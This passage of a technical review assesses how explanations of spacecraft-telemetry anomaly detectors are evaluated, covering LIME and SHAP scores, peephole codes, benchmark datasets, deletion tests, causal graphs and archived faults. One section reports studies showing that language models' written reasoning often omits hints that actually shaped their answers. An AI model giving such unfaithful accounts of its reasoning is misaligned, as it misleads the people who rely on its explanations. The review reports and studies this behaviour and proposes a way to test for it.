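When every rendezvous started the same way, LIME ranked a correct channel among its top three in 73 per cent of flights and SHAP in 82 per cent. When the starts varied, the figures were 60 and 64 per cent. The chance of a random ranking doing this depends on the number of channels, which differed between flights. If two channels are correct, a random ranking puts at least one in the top three 45 per cent of the time with 12 channels and 27 per cent with 21. With fixed starts, both methods did much better than either of these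 random rates.

The results for the turning scenario are less convincing. LIME ranked one of the two correct channels first in 45 per cent of cases and SHAP did so in 41 per cent, but the scenario has at most six channels, so a random order would do so in at least a third of cases.

A second measure, cosine similarity, compares the whole attribution with an ideal one that gives the applied torque twice the weight of the commanded torque. A perfect match scores 1. An attribution that spread its weight evenly over four channels, two of them correct, would score 0.67. The table lists these scores beside the forest's F1 score (the F-score with β = 1). A flight is harder if the fault is mild (δ of 0.5 or more), if the fault starts at 250 seconds or later, or if there are ten or more input channels. Easy flights meet at most one of these conditions, medium flights meet two and hard flights meet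 all three.

| Scenario | Difficulty | Forest F1 | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | Easy | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Turning | Medium | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Rendezvous, fixed start | Easy | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Rendezvous, fixed start | Medium | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Rendezvous, fixed start | Hard | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Rendezvous, varied start | Easy | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Rendezvous, varied start | Medium | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
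| Rendezvous, varied start | Hard | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

SHAP's score falls almost consistently as the forest's F1 score falls. It is 0.70 or higher when F1 is at least 0.48, and close to 0.5 when F1 is 0.32 or lower. The test leaves out every alarm that the forest got wrong, so even correct alarms tend to have worse explanations when the detector is weak.

Detection and explanation quality may be linked partly because mild faults and extra channels make both tasks harder. In Narayan and Martin's plots, explanation quality was even more visibly related to the number of extra channels than to F1.

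A low score could also mean either that the explanation method misrepresented the forest or that the forest relied on the wrong channels, in which case a faithful explanation should score badly. SHAP's scores closely track F1, from which Narayan and Martin infer that it is the more faithful method. This is plausible, but their scores compare attributions with the injected fault, not with the forest's computation. A deletion test on the same forests would check the inference directly.

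The average score fell from 0.67 to 0.48 for LIME and from 0.71 to 0.54 for SHAP when the test accepted only the failed component itself. Narayan and Martin acknowledge that this stricter test is closer to what an engineer needs.

The design also makes the task easier than it would be in service. Within a run, the training and test flights all have a fault in the same type of actuator and on the same axis. Data from the y-axis wheel are of little use to a forest trained only on faults in the x-axis wheel. An explanation method that always named the channel the forest relies on most, regardless of the flight, might therefore score well. A detector for a real spacecraft has to cover many components at once, and the Maryland results do not show how LIME or SHAP would perform on such a detector.

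### Peepholes into a neural network

LIME and SHAP are usually used to explain a detector from its inputs and outputs alone. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the detector's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. The method turns these into short, labelled codes called "peepholes".

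The telemetry comes from an ESA Earth observation mission with four reaction wheels, each with four channels. The detector is an autoencoder with about two million parameters. It takes windows of 16 consecutive samples from all 16 channels, compresses each window into 256 numbers, and reconstructs the window from them. When the reconstruction error passes a threshold, three more steps produce the peephole.

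The first step shortens the activations. The layer that produces the 256 numbers multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of learned weights. A standard decomposition of that matrix finds the directions in *x* that most affect the result, and the program keeps the first 50. With these directions as the columns of $Q'$, the shortened code, or corevector, is

$$v=Q'^{\top}\begin{bmatrix}x\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

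The program then compares the corevector with 50 clusters fitted to earlier ones. For each cluster *i* it computes a likelihood $\gamma_i(v)$, and it turns the likelihoods into shares that sum to 1:

$$d_i=\frac{\gamma_i(v)}{\sum_j \gamma_j(v)}$$

Last, the program attaches names. From labelled examples, Capelli and colleagues count how often each kind of anomaly falls into each cluster, and store the proportions in a table *U*. The peephole is

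$$p=U\,d$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a corevector belongs 70 per cent to cluster A and 30 per cent to cluster B. In A, 90 per cent of the examples were steps and 10 per cent were offsets. In B, 20 per cent were steps and 80 per cent were offsets. The peephole then gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 for a step and 0.31 for an offset. An engineer can follow this arithmetic, although the clusters have no physical meaning.

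Capelli and colleagues made the labelled examples by corrupting normal windows in five ways. They added random noise, a constant offset, a single spike or a step over half the window, or applied a rotation that alters the signal's frequency content. In one set the corruption affected all 16 channels, and in another only the four channels of one wheel. They set the strength of the corruption so that the corrupted and normal signals had the same average energy. The detector found these anomalies almost perfectly, so a poor peephole score cannot be due to missed detections.

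The tests measured whether the peephole identified the right kind of corruption and the right wheel. When all channels were affected, it distinguished the kinds of corruption well, except for the frequency change, which it partly confused with noise and steps. When only one wheel was affected, it distinguished them less well, and offsets were hard to distinguish from steps.

The peepholes were worse at identifying the affected wheel. They did so easily for spikes and noise, but for the other three kinds of anomaly they were heavily biased towards the first wheel, wheel 0. As a result, an engineer could end up inspecting wheel 0 when the offset is on wheel 2.

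Capelli and colleagues interpret this as a bias in the autoencoder, exposed by the peepholes. If they are right, the method explained the autoencoder faithfully, and the developers now know what to fix. But the bias could also arise in the peephole steps, for instance if the shortening discards whatever distinguishes the other wheels. Retraining the autoencoder with the wheels in a different order and repeating the analysis would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

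The peephole's formula also prevents it from showing that an event resembles none of the known kinds. Each column of *U* sums to 1, as do the shares in *d*, so the entries of *p* always sum to 1. A fault that nobody simulated would still appear as some mixture of noise, offset, spike, step and frequency change.

Capelli and colleagues also show one real anomaly that experts had found in the telemetry. The peepholes indicated an offset or a step, which matches the plotted signals. This is encouraging, but it is only one event, and the method had trouble identifying the affected wheel for these kinds of anomaly. The label also doesn't identify the cause, because it describes only the signal's shape, and either a worn bearing or a faulty sensor could produce an offset.

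### What the public datasets label

Studies have often used explanations of real telemetry as illustrations. In *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry*, Cuéllar, Santos and colleagues (2024) used known anomalies from two NASA datasets to design features that capture magnitude, frequency and waveform. Their detector reached 95.3 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall, but these figures measure only detection. They then analysed why the model had flagged a particular case and took the result as proof that the features worked, although an attribution that favours the new features shows only that the model used them. Narayan and Martin describe the explanation part as "cursory".

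Scoring the explanations would have required labels beyond "anomaly here". Three newer datasets differ in how far they provide them.

| Dataset | Source | Labels | What an explanation's score can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATS | Simulated system, 17 channels | Start and end, category, first channel affected, other channels possibly affected | Whether it finds where the anomaly began and how it may have spread |
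| ESA-ADB | Three ESA missions, 224 channels | Start and end on each affected channel, class and category of event | Whether it finds the affected channels and subsystems |
| OPSSAT-AD | One small ESA satellite, 9 channels | Each segment nominal or anomalous | Nothing about channel or cause |

All three can support faithfulness tests, which need a model and its inputs but no fault labels.

Solenix's *Controlled Anomalies Time Series (CATS) Dataset* (2023) comes closest to a test of root causes. ESA's explanation service was also tried on it. The dataset simulates a generic system with four commands, three outside influences and ten telemetry readings, and has 200 injected anomalies in five million time steps. Each anomaly is labelled with a "root cause channel", the signal where it first becomes visible. A random guess would pick this channel one time in 17, so a high score is informative.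 However, as with the stopped cooler, the first signal to change may not belong to the broken part. Solenix also made the anomalies easy for people to see, with very large spikes or oscillations, and left out noise. A good result on CATS is therefore best read as a first screening.

The ESA benchmark, ESA-ADB, uses real telemetry. *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection*, a later, peer-reviewed version by Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, covers 1,430 events, of which 157 are anomalies. Engineers and machine learning experts marked each channel separately, because one event can affect channels in different ways. They also grouped events by main cause, such as resets, power drops and solar flares, into classes that a classifier could learn. But the published data hide the channel names and units, so nobody outside the project can connect a channel to a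 heater or valve and check a diagnosis against the hardware.

The benchmark's team set nine requirements for detectors, one of which is to list the affected channels. They expect this list to save engineers considerable effort and to improve trust, but they rank it as a "should" and a clear yes-or-no alarm as a "must". The two requirements can conflict. The benchmark tested an adapted version of Telemanom, a NASA program that forecasts telemetry and flags large errors. On six channels of the first mission, pruning its weaker detections raised its score for finding events from 0.178 to 0.786. According to the earlier preprint by Kotowski and colleagues, pruning also lowered its score for naming the affected channels from 0.837 to 0.362. A mission that chose the detector with the fewest false alarms would therefore get a much worse list of channels.

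*The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry* (Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues, 2024) presents OPSSAT-AD, a dataset of 2,123 short segments of telemetry from three magnetometer and six photodiode channels. Each segment has 18 computed features, such as its variance or number of peaks. An attribution method could rank these features by their influence on a detector's output, and might show that the detector reacted to the number of peaks. Each segment contains only one channel, so the dataset cannot test whether an explanation identifies the affected channel. The labels also do not give the cause of an anomaly.

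Ruszczak and colleagues also report a consensus that the two most used NASA collections, from the SMAP satellite and the Curiosity rover's mission (MSL), are unsuitable as benchmarks, because many anomalies are trivial, some labels are wrong, and commands have no meaningful correlation with the telemetry. The lack of correlation would especially affect explanations, since whether a change is a fault often depends on the command history.

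### Deletion scores on time series

When labels are missing, researchers usually rely on deletion tests instead. Recent work on time series from other fields shows that the scores from these tests can depend heavily on choices that a summary table leaves out.

The sharpest check used artificial data, for which both kinds of score were available. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions*, hid one pattern in each noisy series of 150 points. The pattern was a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a trend, and it was either stronger or longer in one of the two classes. Two neural networks learned to classify the series, nearly always with F1 above 0.9, and three attribution methods then ranked the time points by importance. A deletion-type score measured how much faster the network's confidence fell when the top-ranked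 points were removed first than when the bottom-ranked points were. A second score measured how well the ranking recovered the hidden pattern.

The two scores correlated only weakly and often differed on which class had the better explanations. This may be because a network can recognise a long pattern from a small part of it. An attribution that marks only this part is faithful but misses most of the labelled region. Faithfulness and correctness can therefore diverge even on clean data with an accurate model, so a good deletion score on unlabelled telemetry is weak evidence that an explanation marks the fault.

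The work followed up on *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer et al., 2025), which had reported that scores differ between classes within the same dataset, based on tests with existing datasets. An average over all alarms could therefore hide poor explanations for one type of fault, so a supplier would need to report scores for each type separately.

Averages can also hide differences between individual cases. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting* (2026) tested attributions on 30 series and found that deleting points in the order given by the attributions harmed the forecast much more than deleting them at random. The mean gap was 0.22 and highly significant, but its standard deviation across series was 0.24. If the gaps were normally distributed, roughly 18 per cent of series would have explanations no better than a random order.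 An engineer resolving one alarm cannot tell from the average whether that alarm's explanation is better than a random order.

Deletion and insertion tests also depend on a choice that is easy to overlook, the value used to replace an input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods in these tests is highly sensitive to this value. For telemetry, replacing a reading with the channel's mean, its previous value or noise could favour different methods.

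It also matters whether an explanation treats time points or frequencies as the inputs. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) reports a test on a model that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor. Removing the top 3 per cent of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while removing the top 3 per cent of time points changed it by 10. The two tests are not exactly equivalent, because removing one frequency alters every point in the signal. Still, a plot that highlights moments in time may not explain a detector that reacts to the vibration of a reaction wheel very well.

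*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) treats a group of related channels over a stretch of time as one player in the Shapley calculation. It did well in deletion tests and at recovering artificial patterns. The paper cautions that the recovery test may favour the method, because the patterns consisted of such groups and stretches. The same caution applies to the peepholes, because their test anomalies came from the same five recipes as their labels.

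Some of these problems have simple remedies. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026), on faults in electrical power signals, reports agreement with the physical disturbance separately from faithfulness to the classifier. It also deletes the signal in blocks of one fixed size, so that no method gains an advantage from its own resolution. As Sarpong and Commey note, a score that only checks whether the shares sum to the model's output is of little use, because methods built to satisfy that sum pass automatically.

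### Written reasons from language models

Some designs pass an alarm's SHAP scores to a language model, which writes a diagnosis and suggests an action. This can add a second source of error, because the text may not depend on the scores even if SHAP describes the detector accurately.

The usual test is to add a cue that should influence a model's answer and check whether its written explanation mentions the cue. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by reordering the options in multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent across 13 tasks. Their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

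More recent models that write out long reasoning before answering have the same problem. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often models acknowledged using hints inserted into questions. Among the cases where a model had used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 per cent on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The same test can be run on a current product, but these figures should not be applied to it, because later models may do better or worse.

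Neither experiment used telemetry, but the method would be simple to adapt to an alarm tool. A tester could keep the alarm fixed, swap the SHAP scores of wheel current and wheel temperature, and ask for a new diagnosis. If the text still gives the current as the cause, it probably draws on the language model's general knowledge of wheels. If the diagnosis changes with the swap, it reflects the SHAP scores, which the tester still has to check against the detector.

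### Rare faults, ageing hardware and human readers

Every flight in the Maryland tests had a fault, and a fifth of the segments in OPSSAT-AD are anomalous. Faults are much rarer in operation. The first mission in ESA-ADB has 118 annotated anomalies in 14 years, or about one every six weeks. An engineer may therefore mostly read explanations of false alarms, which neither the Maryland study nor the peepholes study scored.

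The peepholes detector's threshold keeps false alarms below one window in a thousand, which still allows up to 120 false alarms on data the size of its test set (about 120,000 windows). Each would come with a label such as "step, wheel 0". A harmless manoeuvre with a confident fault label may well take longer to dismiss than one with no label. Measuring this would require a test set with realistic numbers of rare nominal events, and explanations scored on whether they help to rule out a fault.

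Ageing is a separate difficulty. Kotowski and colleagues list gradual component degradation and changes between mission phases among the normal features of telemetry. The simulated Maryland spacecraft does not wear out, and its faults are sudden losses of a fixed fraction of power. The peepholes study uses a 16-sample window, which is too short to show a drift over months.

*Embedded Spacecraft Fault Detection* (Phillips, 2026), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, tests a fault detector for small satellites on a simulated spacecraft. The detector predicts each temperature and raises an alert when the difference from the measured value persists. The alert gives the affected part, the direction and size of the deviation, and the evidence that triggered it. Phillips calls this information faithful to the detector but not diagnostic, and leaves engineers on the ground to find the cause.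 The detector found all 36 of the events it was meant to catch as long as its predictions matched the simulated spacecraft. When Phillips introduced small, lasting errors into the predictions, so that they no longer described normal temperatures, the detector could get stuck in a state of false alarm.

Such an alert would still be faithful, because it would correctly report that the battery was warmer than predicted, but the reader would have no sign that the prediction was out of date. In Phillips's tests, letting the predictions adjust themselves brought false alarms back to nearly their original level. However, he warns that unchecked adjustment could make the detector treat a slowly developing fault as normal. He also ran the detector on real data from the FUNcube-1 satellite, but without event labels he could only inspect how it behaved, so he claims no detection rate or false alarm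 rate for real faults.

None of these tests on spacecraft data measured what a person did with the explanation. For the Maryland scores, Narayan and Martin also averaged each attribution over all the correctly flagged moments of a flight. An engineer who has just received an alarm has only the attribution for that moment, which may be much noisier than the average.

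## Tests on archived flight data with known faults

Mission archives contain faults that occurred in flight, sometimes with an engineer's report on what went wrong. A researcher can replay the telemetry from such a fault through a program that explains its alarms, then compare the explanation with the report. This would test fault correctness on real hardware, with the noise and ageing that simulators leave out. Most published studies do not make this comparison.

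### Causal graphs from ground station contacts

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) runs satellites from its German Space Operations Center. From January 2022 to December 2025, DLR's *CausalAnomalies* project developed algorithms that find anomalies and give a causal explanation for them. *Explaining Satellite Anomalies* (Schefels, Ben Salem and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on telemetry from ground station contacts, the periods in which a satellite sends its data down to an antenna. The telemetry includes the strength of the station's signal, whether the satellite's receivers have locked onto it, and how far its frequency has shifted.

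The team first ran three anomaly detectors on 1,447 contacts from 2018, and together the detectors flagged 32 of them. A system engineer at the operations centre inspected these and accepted eight as true anomalies. Nobody inspected the other 1,415 contacts, so the number of anomalies the detectors missed is unknown.

Learning the causal graph was a separate step. The algorithm, PCMCI+, looks for pairs of variables that remain related after it has accounted for the others. To test *A* and *B* given a set of other variables *C*, it predicts each of them from *C* by linear regression and correlates the leftovers:

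$$r_A=A-\hat{A}(C)\qquad r_B=B-\hat{B}(C)\qquad \rho=\operatorname{corr}(r_A,r_B)$$

If ρ is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the program draws no link between *A* and *B* in the graph. For example, two receivers may both lock when the signal is strong. Their locks are then correlated, but the correlation should vanish once the program accounts for signal strength. The program then links each lock to signal strength, but not to the other lock.

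The program repeats these tests at several time lags. Lagged links point forward in time, because a cause cannot follow its effect. For simultaneous links, the pattern of independences only sometimes determines the direction. Schefels and colleagues allowed lags of up to two steps on a half-second time grid, so the graph can only contain delays of up to one second. It would not show the slow warming of a transmitter as a delayed effect.

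The method also assumes that the relationships stay constant over time and that no unmeasured variable drives two measured ones. The second assumption is doubtful during a satellite pass, because the geometry of the pass determines both the satellite's distance from the station, which affects signal strength, and its relative speed, which shifts the frequency. None of the seven telemetry variables in the graphs describes that geometry, so an arrow between signal strength and frequency shift could be an artefact.

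A variant of the algorithm pools several contacts to get more data. The team applied it to two random sets of 20 normal contacts and compared the resulting graphs by eye. Most links were weak, but many appeared in both graphs, such as an arrow from the second receiver's signal strength to its lock. Others appeared in only one graph, and the tests gave contradictory directions for some links. Schefels and colleagues found the graphs similar enough to build some trust but called for further analysis. The similarity is evidence that the results are stable, but not that they are correct, because an unmeasured common cause would put the same wrong arrow in both graphs.

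The last step is to follow the arrows back from a flagged parameter. Rings, Ben Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis in Causal Anomaly Detection*, describe this as tracing the spread of an anomaly backwards through the graph to its origin. In its simplest form, if *F* is the set of flagged variables and Pa(*i*) is the set of variables with an arrow into *i*, the candidate causes are

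$$R=\{\,i\in F:\ \mathrm{Pa}(i)\cap F=\varnothing\,\}$$

If the second receiver's lock and signal strength are both abnormal, the trace goes from the lock to the signal strength and ends there unless something further upstream is abnormal. If the first receiver's signal strength is abnormal too, the trace cannot continue, because one of the DLR graphs links the two signal strengths without a direction. A badly pointed antenna on the ground could not appear in the answer because no variable represents it.

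Rings and colleagues state in their abstract that a satellite case study demonstrates the approach's effectiveness, but they don't give the number of events or a confirmed cause. DLR restricts the full poster to its own staff, so an outside reviewer cannot check the claim.

In the study of ground station contacts, Schefels and colleagues tested whether an anomalous contact produces a different graph from a normal one. This is easier than tracing a flagged parameter to a cause, which they did not do. Engineers had identified one anomalous contact among the 907 successful ones in the archive. Its graph looked quite different from the pooled graphs, but so did the graphs of three randomly chosen normal contacts, which also differed from one another. Schefels and colleagues concluded that graphs from single contacts are too unstable to single out the anomaly.

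The study also shows that ground truth can be unreliable. Only one of the 32 flagged contacts had a known error report, which engineers wrote in 2018, but the engineer who inspected the candidates labelled that contact as normal. The reported problem may not have been visible in the plots, or the engineer may have overlooked it. Counting this contact as an anomaly would raise the number of correct flags from eight to nine. It would also overturn the finding that no two detectors found the same true anomaly, because two had flagged it.

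DLR's later work does not yet fill the gap. *Towards Explainable Anomaly Detection for Satellite Telemetry* (Schefels, Balan and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 potential anomalies with counterfactual explanations and compares the causal graph with the detectors' own root-cause analysis. The two may agree and still both be wrong, because they rely on the same telemetry. DLR's *QCoKaIn* (2026) is a plan to combine causal inference with quantum machine learning on data from the life-support system of Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station.

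Other industries have better test data. Lambert (2025), who also co-wrote the study of ground station contacts, presented results on a water-treatment dataset with 51 variables, in which some anomalies come from simulated attacks. For these anomalies, the point of attack serves as the true explanation. Satellite archives rarely contain anything comparable, because operators do not deliberately cause faults in working spacecraft to obtain labels.

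### Temperature anomalies on Euclid

ESA's Euclid telescope measures the shapes of galaxies, and tiny thermal distortions can bias those measurements. *Machine learning-driven Anomaly Detection and Forecasting for Euclid Space Telescope Operations* (Gómez, Vavrek and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 temperatures from February to August 2024, and 35 other parameters such as instrument power, motor currents and the angle to the Sun. It used two models built with XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

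The first model predicts a temperature from that temperature's values 15 minutes and an hour earlier. The team trained it on the first two thirds of the data, and a clustering step then flagged periods with unusual prediction errors. The second model estimates the first model's errors from the 35 other parameters, using values up to a day old. SHAP then divides each estimate among these parameters. To investigate an anomaly, the team computed the SHAP values over a ten-day window and plotted the most influential parameters beside the temperature.

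The SHAP values therefore explain the second model, although the first raises the alarm. The first model uses only the temperature's own history, so a faithful explanation of the alarm could not include any other parameter. Gómez and colleagues separated the models because SHAP values for the first would explain its temperature forecast, not the anomaly. Their approach is a reasonable way to search for related parameters, but it does not test whether an explanation is faithful to the detector.

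The data included a known event from June 2024, when Euclid's visible-light instrument, VIS, went into safe mode and its heat output dropped suddenly until the team had rebooted it and resumed operations. A temperature sensor on the baseplate near VIS registered the largest anomaly, between 17 and 27 June. The most important parameters for this sensor, by SHAP value, were the temperature of a connecting ring one day earlier and the current of the VIS shutter motor 10 and 30 minutes earlier. For a sensor on the VIS radiator, whose top anomaly ran from 15 to 25 June, they were the same motor current, the power of a VIS unit and a solar angle from the day before.

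These results are plausible. The power reading reflects how much heat the instrument produces, so its high rank fits the known drop. The shutter motor probably did not cool the baseplate, and its current may only show whether VIS is operating. Gómez and colleagues attribute the one-day delay of the ring temperature to the time heat takes to spread. But the same shutdown could also have cooled the ring, in which case its earlier readings would help the model recognise a long episode even though the ring's cooling did not cause it.

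Gómez and colleagues did not check any of these relationships against a confirmed cause. They say that SHAP does not directly infer causality and that tracing the physics from root cause to consequences was beyond the scope of an initial study. They had not yet used their models to explore the baseplate's known sensitivity to changes in the spacecraft's orientation and in VIS heat output, and they leave a systematic test on known anomalies to future work. They also do not address why VIS entered safe mode, which the flight control team would probably ask first.

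Another problem is that the team fitted the second model to the same two months of data that it then explained. The safe mode was a major disturbance in this period, and a flexible model can fit it using any parameter that happened to change at the same time. A stricter test would fit the model on other events and check whether it still ranks the VIS power highly for this one. The inputs also include groups of similar temperature sensors, some strongly correlated. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, warn that attributions become unreliable when a method ignores dependencies between variables and over time.

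Dijkstra (2025) involved engineers more directly in *Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection in XMM-Newton Instrument Telemetry Data*, a master's thesis that Gómez co-supervised. Dijkstra found over 40 candidate anomalies in the telemetry of XMM-Newton, an ESA X-ray telescope, and discussed some of them with instrument engineers. They discussed whether the detections were real but did not test explanations.

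### Importance charts and anomaly categories

GalaxAI, an earlier toolbox for ESA missions, explains forecasts instead of alarms. Kostovska, Petković and colleagues (2021) applied it to forecasts of the power that Mars Express uses for its 33 heater lines and of the times at which Integral enters and leaves the Van Allen radiation belts. Doughnut charts show how much each type of input matters for each heater line. One of the underlying scores is the increase in the model's error when an input's values are shuffled at random, which roughly indicates how much the model relies on that input.

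A mission can eventually check such forecasts against the power used or the radiation measured, but it has no equivalent check for the charts. Kostovska and colleagues present the charts as a way to increase trust and understanding, but report no fault events, no comparison with a known cause and no test with users. The toolbox lets people remove inputs and rerun the analysis, so a thermal engineer could use it for a simple deletion test of a chart.

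Calian, a Canadian company, instead assigns anomalies to categories that correspond to an operational response. *Detecting and Classifying Spacecraft Anomalies into Operational Categories Using Artificial Intelligence* (Qian, DeJong and colleagues, 2025) describes these categories as reflecting the root cause, severity, impact and recovery actions. Such a label can serve as a brief explanation, since it suggests to the controller what sort of fault has occurred and what to do about it.

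The team tested four categories on data from the Canadian satellite NEOSSat. For each category, it ran Telemanom once on all channels and once on only those that operators associate with that category. The label therefore comes from the choice of channels, and Telemanom does not work out a cause.

| Category | F1, all channels | F1, selected channels | Precision, selected channels |
|---|---|---|---|
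| 1 | 0.018 | 0.488 | 0.336 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.024 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that selecting the channels clearly helps. It helped with the first category, but the score for the third fell, and the scores for the second and fourth remained very low. A precision of 0.001 means roughly one in a thousand detections belonged to the category, so a controller who treated such a label as a diagnosis would nearly always start the wrong procedure.

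The second half of the paper uses a simulation, not telemetry, to study combining detectors that use labelled training data with detectors that don't. A random generator sets whether each time step is anomalous, and the simulated detectors are right with a preset probability. The simulation can be used to compare rules for switching between detectors, but it has no channels or faults on which to base an explanation. The paper neither produces nor tests explanations.

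The root-cause function in ESA's monitoring software also needs its own evaluation. *Advancing spacecraft health monitoring and control with AI through continual learning* (De Canio, Semola and De Caro, 2025) lists root-cause investigation as one of the four elements of the agency's Spacecraft Monitoring AI suite, but its experiments test only forecasting.

### How many faults, and who judged them

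The table separates the detections in the DLR study from its causal graphs, because different people judged them.

| Study | Events | Source of ground truth | Judges | Claim about explanations tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schefels and colleagues, detections | 32 flagged contacts, 8 accepted | Inspection by an engineer; one error report from 2018 | One engineer from DLR's own operations centre; no blinding reported | None |
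| Schefels and colleagues, graphs | 1 anomalous contact | Engineers' report | The authors, by eye; no blinding reported | None; a preliminary test of fault correctness failed |
| Gómez and colleagues | 1 known safe-mode event; results for 2 sensors | Known instrument shutdown | The authors; no blinding reported | None; they judged plausibility |
| Dijkstra | Over 40 detections | Discussion of some detections with engineers | Instrument engineers; no blinding reported | None |
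| Kostovska and colleagues | No faults | None for the charts | None | None |
| Qian and colleagues | 4 categories; number of events not given | Operational category labels | None for reasons | None |

None of these studies tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model or improved decisions, and none measured how often an explanation named the confirmed cause. They are better evidence that researchers can run these methods on real telemetry than that the explanations are accurate or useful.

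A detector had selected every contact in the DLR inspection, so the inspection could not have been properly blind. Mixing in unflagged contacts, without telling the engineer which were which, would have shown how often the engineer sees anomalies in ordinary data. A second judge would also have helped. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) reports that the ESA benchmark's team cross-checked its experts' labels with algorithms.

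### Why a convincing replay can mislead

A replay gives the researcher information that the flight control team did not have. The second Euclid model used data from the whole safe-mode episode, including the recovery, to explain how it began. Of DLR's three detectors, the one that performed best on the inspected contacts compares each stretch of telemetry with the rest of the record, including later contacts, so it could not have computed the same score on the day. A fair replay would cut off the data at the moment of the alarm and fix all settings before anyone opens the fault report.

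Hindsight also affects the labels. Qian and colleagues point out that teams reclassify anomalies as they learn more about root causes or change their recovery procedures. An explanation that matches today's label might have contradicted the label engineers used during the event.

With only a few confirmed faults, even a perfect record means little. If a method correctly explains all *n* of *n* independent faults, the lower limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is

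$$p_{\min}=0.05^{1/n}$$

If a method succeeds on every fault in a test, the one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound on its success rate is 5 per cent for one fault, 69 per cent for eight and 86 per cent for 20. One success is therefore compatible with a method that is nearly always wrong. Repeated alarms from the same fault do not count as independent. For example, the two Euclid sensors have overlapping anomaly windows and may both have been responding to the VIS shutdown.

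A loose standard of success makes small samples even less informative. Suppose an engineer would accept any of ten of Euclid's 35 parameters as a sensible explanation for a cold baseplate (ten is an invented figure). Three parameters drawn at random would include at least one of those ten 65 per cent of the time. If evaluators wrote down the acceptable answers beforehand, they could calculate this chance level for each event.

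Selection can also make a method look better than it is. Gómez and colleagues show two of their 11 temperatures, citing limited space, and Capelli and colleagues show one real reaction-wheel event as an illustration. Both choices are acceptable in an early paper, but readers cannot tell how the method did on the other cases. The archive is also selective. It has a confirmed cause only where engineers found one, which probably favours faults with clear symptoms, although teams may most want help with the faults that nobody ever explained.

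An engineer's agreement with an explanation is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model. Engineers judge a list of parameters by what they know about the spacecraft, and the list does not show them how the model reached its output. If the Euclid model had relied on an irrelevant solar angle, a faithful explanation would have named that angle and looked wrong, while an unfaithful one that named the VIS power would have looked right. The engineer might then have trusted a model that would fail at the next change of orientation. To check whether an explanation is faithful, the developers would need to run a faithfulness test, such as infidelity, on the model.

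## Surveys, workshops and demonstrations with mission staff

Developers have asked mission staff what they want from explanations and have shown them prototypes for feedback. This is a good way to learn what staff need, but developers have mostly collected opinions and rarely measured whether staff diagnosed faults faster or more accurately with the explanations.

### A survey on distrust

In *AI-based Spacecraft Operations and the Issue of Lacking Trust*, Hülsmann and Förstner (2023) used a questionnaire to survey space operations professionals in Germany and the rest of Europe. They asked about concerns over using AI in space systems and about which tools, guidelines and standards would help such systems move from research into use. They presented their first results at the International Astronautical Congress in October 2023.

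Kotowski and colleagues summarise the main finding as follows: the key barriers to wider adoption are a lack of trust and the black-box character of AI models. The public abstract doesn't give the number of respondents, the questions or any percentages, so it is hard to judge how widespread these concerns are. The final results don't appear to have been published.

The survey was designed to explain why people distrust AI, and people asked about their concerns will usually name some, even if they would happily use the tool. The survey also cannot show that explanations would remove the barrier. An engineer who objects to a black box might get a SHAP chart with every alarm and still ignore the tool because most of its alarms are false. Hülsmann and Förstner themselves argue that building trust also requires evaluating performance, robustness and how developers test a system.

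The number of respondents matters because few people do this kind of work. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* reports a survey of potential crew members, not ground controllers, in which 25 of 123 people replied. If *s* of the *n* people who reply agree with a statement, the share *p* of the whole group of *N* people who agree lies somewhere in the range

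$$\frac{s}{N}\;\le\;p\;\le\;\frac{s+(N-n)}{N}$$

Suppose that 20 of the 25 said they would trust an AI that explained itself (an invented figure). That is 80 per cent of the replies, but the share of the whole group could be anywhere from 16 to 96 per cent. The true share is probably not at either extreme, but 80 per cent may not represent the group, because people with strong views on AI may well be more likely to reply.

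### ESA's explanation service

Kotowski and colleagues describe ESA's "Assurance for Space Domain AI Applications" project, which took place at the European Space Operations Centre (ESOC). The team wrote a catalogue of explanation methods and built software that applies some of them.

The catalogue has separate parts for tables, images, text and time series, because many methods work by altering the input, and which alterations make sense depends on the type of data. Each part has sections for end users, developers and researchers. The team plans to use the catalogue to prepare checklists for all projects that supply AI to the agency.

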